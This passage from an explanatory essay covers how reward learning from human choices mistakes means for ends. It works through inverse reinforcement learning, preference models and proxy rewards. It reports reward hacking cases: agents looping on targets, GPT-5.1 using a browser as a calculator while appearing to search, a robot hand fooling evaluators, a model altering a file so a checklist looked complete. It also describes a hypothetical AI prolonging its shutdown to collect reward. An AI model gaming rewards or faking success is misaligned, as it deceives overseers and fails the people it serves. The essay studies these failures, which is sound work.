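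### Assumptions that settle the question

One solution is to assume that we know what people want and infer only their beliefs. Rawat and Rust cite a 2025 study in which Anderson and colleagues estimated what professional tennis players believe about how the direction of a serve affects their chance of winning. Anderson's team assumed that a server gets a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it, and that the server's beliefs have a fairly simple mathematical form. The first assumption is reasonable in tennis, though a player saving energy for the next set might seem to have misjudged his serves.

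Economists more often assume that people's beliefs are true, which they call rational expectations, and infer the rewards. With Ron, this would lead them to mistake a false belief for a terminal preference. By the true cure rates, A is ahead of B by 80, so an economist who sees him choose B has to conclude that he values taking B for its own sake at least 80 more than taking A.

Even true beliefs do not determine the potentials, so economists usually also assume that they know the reward for one "anchor" action in every state. In a classic model of bus maintenance, the anchor is replacing the engine, whose cost is part of the model. In Lee and colleagues' 2026 study of serialised fiction, which Rawat and Rust describe, the anchor is giving up on the story, which has a reward of 0. Suppose we know that ice cream gives Alice a pleasure of 6 and that health is worth 10. Ice cream then totals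 9. Vegetables must total 2 more, or 11, and health contributes 9 of that, so their pleasure must be 2. But if we wrongly fix the worth of health at 0, ice cream totals 6, and we infer that vegetables give her a pleasure of 8. We would then expect her to refuse the healthier ice cream.

Kang calls the anchor a normalisation rather than a restriction, because it can accommodate any pattern of choices. Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous", because a wrong anchor can fit the observed behaviour perfectly and still give wrong predictions. Both descriptions are correct. Because the anchor is compatible with any behaviour, we can't learn from behaviour that it is wrong.

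We could instead restrict the form of the reward. If Alice's reward depends only on whether she ends up healthy, and not on what she eats, then a lead of 2 must come from the 0.6 difference in her chances of being healthy, so health is worth 2/0.6, or about 3.3. This restriction assumes that Alice values vegetables only as a means. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning uses a similar restriction to separate the reward from the potential. Rawat and Rust describe an experiment in which researchers disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged "ant". An ant trained by an older imitation method failed completely, while one with the separated reward learned to crawl. Kang shows that the method is guaranteed to recover the true reward only if the reward depends on states alone, every action has a predictable result, the possible moves link the states closely enough, and training reaches an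 exact solution.

We need fewer assumptions about what a person wants if we observe her in environments that work differently. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) proves that two environments are enough to determine the reward, up to a constant, if their transition probabilities or discount factors differ in the right way. The change of recipe illustrates this. Under the old recipe, (*t*ᵥ − *t*ᵢ) + 0.6*h* = 2. Under the new one, both meals are equally healthy and ice cream leads by 4, so *t*ᵥ − *t*ᵢ = −4. Substituting this into the first equation gives *h* = 10.

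The environments have to differ in a relevant way. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that the ambiguity remains if one potential in the first environment and another in the second produce the same altered reward. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives conditions for learning from several experts who share a reward, and shows that identification can fail when the environment includes exogenous variables, which nobody's actions affect, such as the weather. Small differences between environments also help little in practice. If the new recipe raised the chance of good health from 0.3 to only 0.31, vegetables' lead would fall from 2 to 1.9. An error of up to 0.1 in measuring that fall could put the estimated worth of health anywhere from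 0 to 20.

This method also assumes that the person knows how each environment works. If nobody tells Alice about the new recipe, she will keep choosing vegetables by a margin of 2. An observer who thinks she knows about it will calculate that *t*ᵥ − *t*ᵢ = 2 and *h* = 0, and conclude that she loves vegetables and doesn't care about her health.

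## How reward learning mistakes means for ends

An observer who sees only Alice's orders has to guess whether the meals gave her what she wanted. Researchers can learn more by showing people recordings of behaviour, including its results, and asking which recording they prefer. Christiano, Leike and colleagues popularised this approach in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They wanted to train programs on tasks that people can recognise but can't easily demonstrate or score. They used about an hour of human feedback to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

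### Fitting a reward to choices

Christiano and colleagues' method repeats three steps. First, a program trains to collect as much reward as possible under the current estimate of the reward function. Next, the software picks pairs of clips of the program's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and a person says which clip is better, or that they are equally good, or that she can't compare them. Finally, the software adjusts the estimated reward to fit all the answers so far.

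To fit the reward, we need a formula for how people choose. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people add up the reward inside each clip. If the totals are *R*₁ and *R*₂, then

P(clip 1 chosen) = exp(*R*₁) / (exp(*R*₁) + exp(*R*₂))

Under this formula, Alice picks vegetables 50% of the time when their lead is 0, 73% when it is 1, 88% when it is 2, and 95% when it is 3.

The software scores an estimate by its loss, which for each answer is −ln P, where P is the probability the estimate gave to that answer. The loss is 0.05 when P is 0.95, 0.69 when P is 0.5, and 3 when P is 0.05. Fitting the estimate converts how often people choose one clip over another into a difference in reward. If people choose clip 1 over clip 2 in 95 cases out of 100, the average loss is smallest when the estimated reward of clip 1 is higher by ln(95/5), or about 2.9.

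The mistake arises because the reward totals cover only what happens during the clip, and two seconds of a chess game rarely include checkmate. Someone who cares only about winning will still prefer a clip in which the program captures the opponent's queen, because she expects the capture to lead to a win. The software can fit her choice only by assigning reward to something in the clip, so it assigns reward to the capture. Sutton and Barto warned designers against writing in a reward for captures, but here the software learns that reward from the data.

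### Three ways to score a clip

*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) compares three accounts of how people score a clip that passes through states *s*₀, *s*₁ and so on, ending in *s*ₜ.

| Score | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Σ *r*(*s*, *a*) | The reward inside the clip |
| Cumulative advantage | Σ [Q\*(*s*, *a*) − V\*(*s*)] | How far each action falls short of the best one |
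| Bootstrapped return | Σ *r*(*s*, *a*) + V(*s*ₜ) | The reward inside the clip, plus what the person expects to follow |

Christiano and colleagues assume partial return. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) proposed cumulative advantage, though they work with its negative, which they call regret. The advantage of taking action *a* in state *s* is Q\*(*s*, *a*) − V\*(*s*), where Q\*(*s*, *a*) is the total reward to expect from taking *a* and then acting as well as possible, and V\*(*s*) is the total to expect from acting as well as possible from the start. The best action therefore has an advantage of 0, and every worse action has a negative advantage. Marklund and Van Roy prefer the bootstrapped return, in which V is whatever total the person expects, rightly or wrongly.

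In their main example, a person wants a robot to reach a treasure quickly. We can simplify their grid to a row of seven cells, with the treasure in cell 7 and the robot in cell 2. Each step subtracts 1 from the reward and reaching the treasure adds 10, so a cell *n* steps from the treasure has a value of 10 − *n*. In clip A the robot takes one step left, to cell 1. In clip B it takes two steps right, to cell 4. There is a wall to the left of cell 1, but some people wrongly believe the row wraps around, so that a robot going left from cell 1 would appear in cell 7.

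| Score | Person's belief | Clip A | Clip B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Either | −1 | −2 | A |
| Cumulative advantage | There is a wall | −2 | 0 | B |
| Cumulative advantage | The row wraps around | 0 | −3 | A |
| Bootstrapped return | There is a wall | −1 + 4 = 3 | −2 + 7 = 5 | B |
| Bootstrapped return | The row wraps around | −1 + 9 = 8 | −2 + 7 = 5 | A |

If people judged by partial return, everyone would prefer A because it is shorter. It is hard to believe that someone who knows about the wall and has just watched the robot walk away from the treasure would prefer A.

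The other two scores, cumulative advantage and the bootstrapped return, predict the same choices here. When each action has only one possible result, cumulative advantage is the bootstrapped return minus the value of the starting state, which is the same for both clips because both start in cell 2. But a learner that uses cumulative advantage also has to assume that people know how the world works. If its model of the world includes the wall, and it assumes that the person knows about the wall too, it can explain her choice of A only by a large reward at the left end. A learner that uses the bootstrapped return can instead infer that she expects something good to follow from being in cell 1.

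The two scores also treat luck differently. Someone who buys a lottery ticket and wins has made a poor decision with a good outcome. Cumulative advantage measures the quality of the decision, while the bootstrapped return measures the outcome. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either way, depending on their training and how the question is asked.

### How value turns into reward

Suppose that people choose by bootstrapped return, but the software assumes they choose by partial return. Marklund and colleagues proved in 2025 that, in a simple case with unlimited data, the learned reward equals the person's value function plus a constant. In this case, each clip is a single move from one state to another, both clips in a pair start from the same state, and the comparisons connect all the states.

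Both clips start from the same state, so that state's reward adds the same amount to both scores and cancels out. The person's choice then depends only on the difference in value between the two end states, and the software's prediction depends only on the difference in their estimated rewards. The loss is smallest when the predictions match the choices, so the two differences must be equal.

For example, suppose a person values two chess positions at 5 and 2, although neither has any reward of its own. She chooses the first about 95% of the time (1/(1 + e⁻³)), and the software records that it has 3 more reward than the second. If she also chooses the second position over a third 73% of the time, the software records a difference of 1 between those two. It then places the first position 4 above the third, although nobody has compared them. The comparisons have to connect all the states in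 this way, because the data wouldn't determine how far apart two unconnected groups of states were.

The proof doesn't require the person's values to be accurate. If someone thinks the row wraps around, she values cell 1 at 9 and cell 3 at 7, so the software gives cell 1 a reward 2 higher than cell 3's. Her false belief about the wall is then part of the goal the software infers.

With longer clips, the software learns a mixture of reward and value. For example, a person might compare a clip of a robot going from cell 2 to cell 1 and back with one of it going from cell 2 to cell 3 and back. Both clips have a total reward of −2 and end in cell 2, so she is indifferent, even if she believes the row wraps around. These answers imply that cells 1 and 3 have the same reward, but the single-step clips implied that their rewards differ by 2. The software can't fit both, so it learns a difference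 between 0 and 2 that depends on how many clips of each kind people saw.

The choice of clips can even reverse the learned order of two actions. In an example from Marklund and Van Roy, the worse action has a reward of 0 and the better one has a reward of 0.5. If clips of the worse action end in a state valued at 1 and clips of the better action end in a state valued at −1, people score the clips 1 and −0.5, and prefer the clip of the worse action about 82% of the time. If enough of the pairs are like this, the software learns a higher reward for the worse action. This can happen even when people value the states correctly.

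### Why the mistake is sometimes harmless

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation for why assuming partial return has worked so well despite being a poor account of how people choose. If people choose by cumulative advantage, software that assumes partial return learns the advantage of each action and treats it as reward. The best action in every state has an advantage of 0 and worse actions have negative advantages, so a program that collects as much advantage as possible takes the best action every time.

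This is a case of the harmless change to a reward function that Ng, Harada and Russell described, with each state's potential set to its value. In the theorem about single moves, the learned reward adds a state's value when the program enters the state but doesn't subtract it when the program leaves, so the program can collect that value again on every visit.

It therefore matters whether people allow for where a clip starts. Suppose one clip shows a robot in cell 6, right next to the treasure, stepping away to cell 5, and another shows a robot in cell 1 stepping correctly towards the treasure, to cell 2. Someone who knows about the wall compares them. If she judges by bootstrapped return, the clips score −1 + 8 = 7 and −1 + 5 = 4, so she should prefer the robot that made the mistake, because it is still closer to the treasure. If she judges by cumulative advantage, they score −2 and 0, so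 she should prefer the robot that made the right move. In most of Christiano and colleagues' pairs, the clips also started from different states.

In an early study, Ho, Littman, Cushman and Austerweil (2015) asked whether people who teach with rewards and punishments are reinforcing or communicating. Marklund and colleagues report that the study found evidence that people's feedback often shows how good an action is compared with the best one available, not how much immediate reward it brings. For instance, an owner may praise a dog for turning towards the door. *The cultural evolution of teaching* links the idea that teaching is communication to a theory that infants are born prepared to be taught, and argues that the evidence for that theory is unsound. Ho and colleagues' finding doesn't depend on that theory.

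A program can't gain advantage by going round in circles, because advantage is never above 0. But praise is positive, and Ho and colleagues showed that a program that takes it for reward can have an incentive to stay in states that have no reward.

Something similar can happen with a learned advantage, because adding the same amount to every step changes none of the predictions for clips of equal length. Knox and colleagues' 2022 paper describes a task where each step towards a goal has a reward of -1. If the learned reward is +1 per step, the best plan is never to reach the goal. In the later paper, they trained one program to treat the learned advantage as reward, and had another take the action with the highest learned advantage. The two performed differently in only 75 of 1,080 runs on small grids. In 73 of those, the researchers could predict which program would do better from whether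 the best available loop had a positive or negative total. Adding clips of what happens after the task has ended, when every further step is worth 0, brought the best learned advantage in each state closer to 0. Knox and colleagues still warn designers against trusting the method, because a bias towards finishing or not finishing often remains.

### Keeping a false belief out of the goal

Marklund and Van Roy's remedy is to estimate a value function V together with the reward *r*. The software scores each clip by its bootstrapped return and minimises the same loss as before. It can then fit all the answers of the person who thinks the row of cells wraps around. It learns from the round trips that cells 1 and 3 have equal reward, and from the single steps that she values cell 1 more than cell 3, by 2. This does not require any information about why she values cell 1 more or whether she is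 right to.

They tested this on a 5 by 5 grid with two simulated humans who both wanted a robot to go to the top right corner and stay there. Both expected the robot to make progress on 90% of its steps and to stay put otherwise. One knew that the robot couldn't pass through walls. The other thought it could go out on one side and come in on the opposite side, and so placed a high value on every corner. The software recovered the shared goal from either human's choices between short random clips that ended in different states. This took about 15,000 comparisons for a typical error of 0.1, with the learned rewards scaled to run from 0 to 1.

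Learning was much slower when the researchers multiplied one human's values by 2, 4 or 8, and faster when both clips ended in the same state. This follows from the choice formula. Suppose one clip contains 1 more unit of reward than the other. If both end in the same state, the person chooses the clip with more reward 73% of the time, compared with 50% if the rewards were equal. If that clip also ends in a state valued 3 higher, the person chooses it 98% of the time, compared with 95% if the rewards were equal, and this smaller difference is harder to detect. If the state is valued 24 higher, the person chooses that clip almost every time whether or not the rewards are equal, so the software learns almost nothing about the reward.

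The simulated humans chose exactly as the formula says, so the experiment tests the software but not whether people choose that way. Marklund and Van Roy prove that the reward is recoverable in general under three conditions. Some reward function must capture the person's preferences between whole futures. She must also have one fixed picture of how the robot will behave and how the world will respond, and prefer one clip to another exactly when she prefers the future it would lead to in that picture. Finally, the effects of a clip must eventually fade in that picture.

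People could easily violate the second assumption. A person who sees the robot bump into the left wall may realise that the row doesn't wrap around, which would change her values from one clip to the next. If she sees it steer clumsily, she may expect more clumsiness later, so her expectations depend on the whole clip, not just its last state. She must also be able to tell from the clip whether her goal has been met, because the method handles false beliefs about what will happen after a clip but not mistakes about what happened in it.

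Marklund and Van Roy also ask what each kind of learner recovers from unlimited data if people choose differently than the learner assumes. Where people choose by cumulative advantage, the learner knows how the environment works.

| How people choose | Learner assumes partial return | Learner assumes cumulative advantage | Learner assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Right goal | Can be wrong | Right goal |
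| Cumulative advantage, true beliefs | Right goal | Right goal | Right goal |
| Cumulative advantage, false beliefs | Can be wrong | Can be wrong | Can be wrong |
| Bootstrapped return | Can be wrong | Can be wrong | Right goal |

The bootstrapped return does at least as well as the others in every row, but it fails when people with false beliefs judge moves by what they expect to happen and ignore what does happen. Such a person would approve of a robot in cell 1 walking left into the wall, even though the clip shows it going nowhere. All three learners would then infer a reward for walking into the wall.

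### Tests with real people

In an experiment from Knox and colleagues' 2022 paper, people recruited online compared clips of a delivery van on a 10 by 10 grid. The van earned $50 for reaching its destination and lost $50 for hitting a sheep, and each move had a small cost that depended on the road surface. Before comparing clips, the participants learned the rules and drove the van themselves. After removing people who had misunderstood the task or weren't paying attention, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

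When the difference in money between two clips was held fixed, people tended to prefer the clip that improved the van's prospects more. The average loss was 0.69 for random guessing, 0.62 for partial return and 0.57 for regret. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 50%, 54% and 57% for the answer a person actually gave. Regret explains the answers better, but neither model predicts individual answers well, partly because people could also call two clips the same.

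When there were few preferences to learn from, programs trained with the regret model performed almost perfectly more often than those trained with the partial return model. With large sets of preferences, both models led to nearly perfect driving. However, Knox and colleagues had collected some of the pairs only to help the partial return model, and without those pairs, the programs trained with it did worse than a van moving at random.

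This is good evidence that people consider more than what the clip shows, but it doesn't show how they do so. The test of the van's prospects combined the values of the start and end states into one number, so it can't distinguish cumulative advantage from bootstrapped return. The participants had also been taught the true rules, so the experiment provides little evidence about people with false beliefs.

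Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), tried to change people's beliefs directly. They suggest that people judge an action by what they think the program in training will be able to do afterwards. For example, a short road along a cliff is the best route for a perfect driver but dangerous for a clumsy one. In their experiment, one group watched a self-driving car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched nothing. All three groups then chose between clips of faster and more cautious driving.

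With 46 people in each group, those who had seen the crash favoured cautious clips more than those who had seen good driving (*p* = 0.015). The effect was small, neither group differed significantly from the people who had watched nothing, and the analysis used only answers that people gave with extreme confidence. Seeing a crash might also make people care more about safety in general, which would be a change in their ends. Dandekar and colleagues reply that people who had seen the crash also wrote more critically about this car's skills, which suggests that their beliefs about the car had changed, though their ends may have changed too.

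Studies of planning give some independent support to the bootstrapped return. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) cites experiments in which models that plan only a few steps ahead explained people's choices better than a model that plans to the end. It assumes that people add up reward over those few steps and use a learned estimate of value for the rest. However, its method learns from people's actions rather than from their choices between clips.

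### Language models

Chatbot developers use the same choice formula. Human raters compare two replies to a prompt, and the software fits a score to their choices. Each reply counts as a one-step clip. According to Knox and colleagues' 2023 paper, the developers of ChatGPT and similar systems then trained the model to give the reply with the highest score, as if the conversation ended there. This is strange if the score is a reward, since rewards are meant to add up over a whole conversation, but it makes sense if the score is an advantage, because the reply with the highest advantage is by definition the best one to give next. Both interpretations lead to the same training code. Knox and colleagues offer the advantage interpretation as a better explanation of why the procedure works, but they ran no experiments on language models. A developer who wanted to add up scores over many turns would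 need to fit them differently.

Reading the scores as advantages doesn't remove the raters' false beliefs. Suppose raters prefer replies with references because they think these replies are more accurate. The software will give references a higher score, even if they don't make the reply more accurate or don't exist. To tell whether raters value references themselves or only accuracy, the software would need information about what raters expect references to do, which the usual procedure doesn't collect. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) still describes the common method as fitting this kind of formula to totals over each clip, much as Christiano and colleagues did in 2017.

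## What happens when an AI optimises a means

Reward learning can turn a capture in chess, or a reference in a chatbot's reply, into something a program pursues for its own sake. How much harm this does depends on whether the means leads to the end. Suppose a hospital's AI assistant learns its reward from staff approval, and patients like Ron want only to recover. The assistant could then fail in four ways.

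| Failure | What the assistant does | What the staff believed |
|---|---|---|
| A sound means pursued as an end | Fetches medicine A again and again, and gives it to nobody | Fetching A helps patients to recover, which is true if someone then gives it to them |
| A means that never worked | Supplies Ron with medicine B | B cures his pneumonia, which is false |
| A means that has stopped working | Goes on supplying A after the bacteria become resistant | A cures pneumonia, which was true at the time |
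| Approval for something the AI didn't do | Records doses that no patient received | The patients took their medicine, which is false |

### A sound means pursued as an end

Rewarding a program for achieving a sound means can do harm. Marklund and colleagues built a tiny model in which a person values each stage on the way to her goal, but a program rewarded for reaching those stages doesn't go the way she would have gone.

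The model has three states and two actions, "move" and "stay". In the common state, which has a reward of 0, each attempt to move has a small probability ε of taking the agent to the instrumental goal. This goal has a reward of −1, so it is slightly unpleasant, like Ron's queue at the pharmacy. Moving from there takes the agent to the terminal goal, which has a large reward *M*, and then back to the common state. The agent can stay indefinitely at the instrumental goal, but not at the terminal goal. The person wants to maximise the long-run average reward per step.

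Let *M* be 20 and ε be 1/50. An agent that always moves spends an average of 50 steps in the common state, then one at the instrumental goal and one at the terminal goal. Each round takes 52 steps on average and earns −1 + 20 = 19, so the agent averages 19/52, or about 0.37 per step, which is the best any plan can do. The worst possible average is −1, which the agent gets by reaching the instrumental goal and staying there.

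Now suppose the agent maximises a proxy reward that is correct except that the instrumental goal is worth 1 instead of −1. Under this proxy, a full round earns 1 + 20 = 21 over 52 steps, or about 0.40 per step, while staying at the instrumental goal earns 1 per step. The agent therefore stays there and earns a true reward of −1 per step, even though the terminal goal is one move away and is worth the full 20 under the proxy.

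The same error is harmless if the agent can get back to the goal more quickly. With ε = 1/15, a round takes 17 steps on average.

| ε | Steps per round | Proxy reward per step for moving on | Proxy reward per step for staying | True reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 52 | 21/52 ≈ 0.40 | 1 | −1, because the agent stays |
| 1/15 | 17 | 21/17 ≈ 1.24 | 1 | 19/17 ≈ 1.12, because the agent moves on |

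The behaviour switches at ε = 1/19, where a round takes 21 steps and earns a reward of 21. The agent and its reward stay the same, and only the wait for another chance changes.

To state their theorem, Marklund and colleagues need a measure of how far a proxy confuses reward with value. They say that a proxy *r̂* conflates the two to degree β if

*c* · *r̂*(*s*) + *k* = (1 − β) · *r*(*s*) + β · V(*s*)

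for every state *s*, where *r* is the true reward, V is the value under the best plan, and β is above 0 and at most 1. The numbers *c* (which is positive) and *k* only change the unit and the zero. With *M* = 20 and ε = 1/50, the instrumental goal has a value 18.3 higher than the common state, because the prize of 20 is one step away. A proxy reward of 1 there corresponds to a β of about 0.10, and the agent would already stay put at any β above about 0.07.

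By the theorem, no degree of conflation is small enough to be safe in general. Whatever β is, the agent ends up with an average of −1 if *M* is large enough and ε is small enough. Conflation becomes dangerous at roughly ε + 1/*M*, so if *M* is 1,000 and ε is 1/1,000, a proxy that is 99.7% reward and 0.3% value is enough to cause this failure. This happens because value counts the coming prize at every step, while the agent can collect the prize only once a round. An agent rewarded with even a small share of the value can collect that share at every step by standing next to the prize.

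Reward learned from people's choices between single moves can be much further off than this, because it can equal the whole value function. Marklund and colleagues prove that the agent then stays at the instrumental goal whenever *M* is above (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²). For ε = 1/50 this threshold is about 1.02, so the agent gets stuck in almost every case where the terminal goal is worth reaching. It also gets stuck at ε = 1/15, where a credit of 1 did no harm. The people in this proof value every state correctly, so better information about the world wouldn't help them.

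Marklund and colleagues name two conditions that make an environment dangerous in this way. It has high-reward states that the agent can't visit often, and it has high-value states that the agent can visit often but whose own reward is well below average. Many ordinary tasks seem to meet both conditions. For example, a student can graduate only once but can enrol on another course every year.

The theorem covers only the three-state model, and Marklund and colleagues leave a more general one to future work. They also expect their definition of conflation to be too strict for real systems, where a learned reward is unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value. The result also depends on the agent's patience. An agent that gives full weight to the distant future prefers to stay at the instrumental goal for ever, but a less patient agent may not. If each step counted for 0.9 as much as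 the one before, staying would be worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 by the proxy, while moving on would be worth at least 1 + 0.9 × 20 = 19, so the agent would move on.

### Loops in games and in language models

Programs got stuck in this way before anyone proved the theorem. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm described a program that learned to ride a simulated bicycle. It received reward for getting closer to a goal, and it rode in circles. If each metre closer adds 1 to the reward and each metre further away subtracts nothing, a loop that goes ten metres out and ten metres back adds 10 every time. Under potential-based shaping, the ride out would subtract as much as the ride back adds.

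In 2016 Dario Amodei and Jack Clark described a program playing a boat-racing game. It was supposed to finish laps as fast as possible, but it received reward for hitting targets along the course, so it drove in circles hitting the same targets without finishing the lap. In both cases the designers had written the reward themselves to help the program learn, so nobody had misread anyone's choices.

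In a 2018 study, Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games using learned rewards. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to use a ladder to get a key. The agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. This fits the two conditions closely, since completing the level ends the game, whereas the agent can stand on the ladder indefinitely. In Private Eye, the agent walked left and right under a window where a suspect was hiding, instead of jumping up to catch him. Sometimes it jumped and missed. Marklund and colleagues think this has a different explanation, that the learned reward also credited near misses.

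These were simple programs with no information about what a race or a ladder is for. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) tested language models, which might be expected to have that information, on a small text version of the boat race. The models saw the grid and the available moves but no description of the task. They earned visible reward for entering arrow tiles in the right direction, and a hidden score measured whether they completed laps. GPT-5-mini ended up stepping repeatedly on and off a single arrow tile, even after it had described the oscillation in its written reasoning, and had an average hidden score of 12.7. Qwen3-235B-Thinking went round the track and scored 48.4, close to the maximum. A related model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, scored −9.1, which rose to 22.0 when the prompt told it to complete laps. The lack of a stated purpose was therefore only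 part of the problem.

Çağatan and Zhao then trained smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the visible reward. All of them learned the loop. The two largest ended with a visible reward of about 22 and a hidden score near 0. But the Qwen model that completed laps had earned a visible reward of 24, so the loop wasn't a better way to earn reward, unlike in the three-state model. Çağatan and Zhao attribute the result to the models finding the loop at once and never trying a lap. A model can evidently get stuck on a means even when pursuing the end would earn slightly more reward.

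Something similar happens when developers reward a language model for each step of its reasoning. Planning is a means to solving a mathematical problem, but in *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) found that a model can learn to plan and never solve anything if training adds up the scores of the steps. The model's plans scored well and its wrong solutions scored badly, so training made the plans more likely and the wrong solutions less likely. They instead judged each response by its worst step, so that a mistake in the solution also counted against the plan that led to it. This worked much better, though it didn't stop every way of gaming the rewards. They got their best model by mixing in a small share of rewards for correct final answers.

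Repetition is the most common form of the problem. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model that wrote critiques of other models' answers learned to repeat the same critique, which raised its critique reward while its outcome reward fell. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports that models often "farm" partial credit by restating early steps, and subtracts 0.3 from the reward of a response that loops without reaching the answer. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) ties the reward for each step to the final result. Other step rewards rose sharply while the text became repetitive and accuracy declined, but this didn't happen with the linked reward.

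A penalty for repetition stops one loop, but the model may find another. Marklund and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists ask these patients to resist a compulsion, such as washing their hands, for perhaps a minute at first and then for longer. An AI that learned from therapists' transcripts might get reward for each short success. Suppose each success earns 1, and a cure earns 20 but ends the treatment. Curing a patient in 12 sessions would earn 12 + 20 = 32, while keeping him at one-minute exercises every week for a year would earn 52. A decent company would notice and forbid this, but the AI might find another intermediate step to repeat.

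The other hypothetical case is an AI that someone wants to shut down. The usual worry is that an AI will resist because it can't achieve its other goals once it is off. Here the person's goal is the shutdown itself, and the AI gets a reward for each step towards it, such as saving its work and closing its programs. It could then get more reward by staying on and repeating those steps than by finishing. Nobody has observed this, and it could happen only if the AI were rewarded each time it repeated a step.

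### A means that never worked

An agent stuck at the instrumental goal is one move from doing what the person wants, but an assistant that has learned to supply Ron with B is no closer to curing him. Suppose one patient in ten recovers from his type of pneumonia without treatment, so that B's cure rate of 0.1 is the same as taking no medicine. If the assistant gets B to him half the time, his expected utility is 10, and it stays at 10 even if the assistant's makers improve it until it never fails.

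A more reliable assistant may even leave him worse off. Suppose that whenever the assistant fails to deliver B, a nurse gives him A. If the assistant fails half the time, his expected utility is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 90 = 50. If it never fails, his expected utility is 10, because he gets A only when the assistant fails.

The person who thought that the row of cells wrapped around made the same kind of mistake about a robot. A program that maximised the reward learned from her choices would go to the wall, and more computing power would only help it find a shorter route there. Removing the reward after the first visit would stop a loop, but it wouldn't help here because even the first visit is useless. Someone has to correct the belief or keep it out of the reward.

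Searching the web is a useful means of answering questions, but a bug in the training of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 rewarded superficial use of the web tool without checking that it helped. The model began using the browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched, which OpenAI calls "calculator hacking". In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tried to forecast how often this would occur in a later model, GPT-5.4, by having it answer real users' past messages before its release. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, but the rate after release was 35.2, or about one turn in 2,800. Although the behaviour was still rare, this was the largest error in their forecasts. They attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, such as how the tools behaved.

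If a user asks for a sum and the AI uses a browser, the answer may still be right, and the useless search may only waste his time. It is worse if he takes the appearance of a search as evidence that the answer has a source.

### A means that has stopped working

The staff may also be right about a medicine and then cease to be. Suppose A cures 90% of patients with ordinary bacteria but only 10% of those with a resistant strain, and another medicine, C, cures 60% of both. If *s* is the share of patients with the resistant strain, A cures

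0.9(1 − *s*) + 0.1*s* = 0.9 − 0.8*s*

of all patients. While resistance is rare, an assistant with a reward for supplying A does exactly what an assistant with a reward for recovery would do. A falls behind C when *s* passes 0.375.

| Share with the resistant strain | Cured by A | Cured by C | Patients lost per 100 by keeping to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 60% | 0 |
| 0.375 | 60% | 60% | 0 |
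| 0.75 | 30% | 60% | 30 |

An assistant that wanted patients to recover, and tracked who did, would switch to C soon after the crossing point. An assistant that wants to supply A has no reason to switch, because whether patients recover has no bearing on its goal. It would keep supplying A even if it knew the figures in the table and correctly predicted that 70 of the next 100 patients would stay ill, so its failure is not due to ignorance.

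The hospital couldn't have caught the problem by testing the assistant before installing it, unless the tests included a strain that hardly anyone had yet. During training, the same action is best under both rewards for every patient. The staff also made no mistake that anyone could have pointed out to them.

Evolution may have produced desires of this kind. Marklund and colleagues mention that this is how biologists explain our hardwired desires for food and play. Their explanation is that animals learn faster if they want such things directly than if they have to work out how each one helps them have descendants. A strong liking for sugar was useful when sweet food was scarce. It is less useful now that sweet food is easy to get, and learning about diabetes doesn't remove it.

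In machine learning, the environment can change because the system being trained changes. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) studies a language model that makes proposals and a second model that predicts how well each will do, with the predictions serving as reward. The researchers carried out some of the proposals to see how often the training encouraged one that was worse than the average of its group. When they left the second model unchanged, this happened in 18% of cases at step 16, 46% at step 64 and 55% at step 128. When they kept updating it, the figure stayed between 30% and 36%. The fixed model was more accurate at first, but it became less accurate because the proposals moved away from the ones it could judge.

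An agent can fail in a changed environment even when its goal is right. In one of Çağatan and Zhao's tasks, the lava that the agent has to avoid is moved, and the visible reward is the same as the true one. GPT-5-mini averaged −34 where about 40 was possible. In one episode it moved up into the lava because it wrongly thought it was below the gap. Training on the reward fixed this in the smaller models, but training the hospital's assistant further on the old reward would only make it pursue A more strongly.

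### Approval for something the AI didn't do

The staff who approved of A and B knew which medicine the patient had taken, but evaluators can also be wrong about what happened. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. People judged it from a video, and some approved when the hand was only between the camera and the ball, because it seemed to be holding the ball.

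Suppose the robot hand can grasp the ball in 60 attempts out of 100, but can fool the evaluator 80 times out of 100 by hovering between the ball and the camera. Hovering then earns more approval than grasping, so training will favour it, even though the evaluator wants the right thing and knows what a grasp is good for. If she had seen the ball from the other side, her approval would have trained the robot to grasp it.

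An AI that optimises the appearance of success can do more harm as it becomes more capable, because it can get better at producing that appearance. Lang and Forré mention two cases with simulated evaluators. In one, the evaluator couldn't tell whether the agent had reached a diamond or a ghost, and the agent learned to approach the ghost. In the other, a language model altered a file so that a checklist seemed complete. Çağatan and Zhao's tests include a garden in which the agent should water tomatoes but can also step onto a bucket that makes every tomato look watered. GPT-5-mini earned an average visible reward of 13.3 there and a hidden score of 3.4, as we would expect if it had used the bucket.

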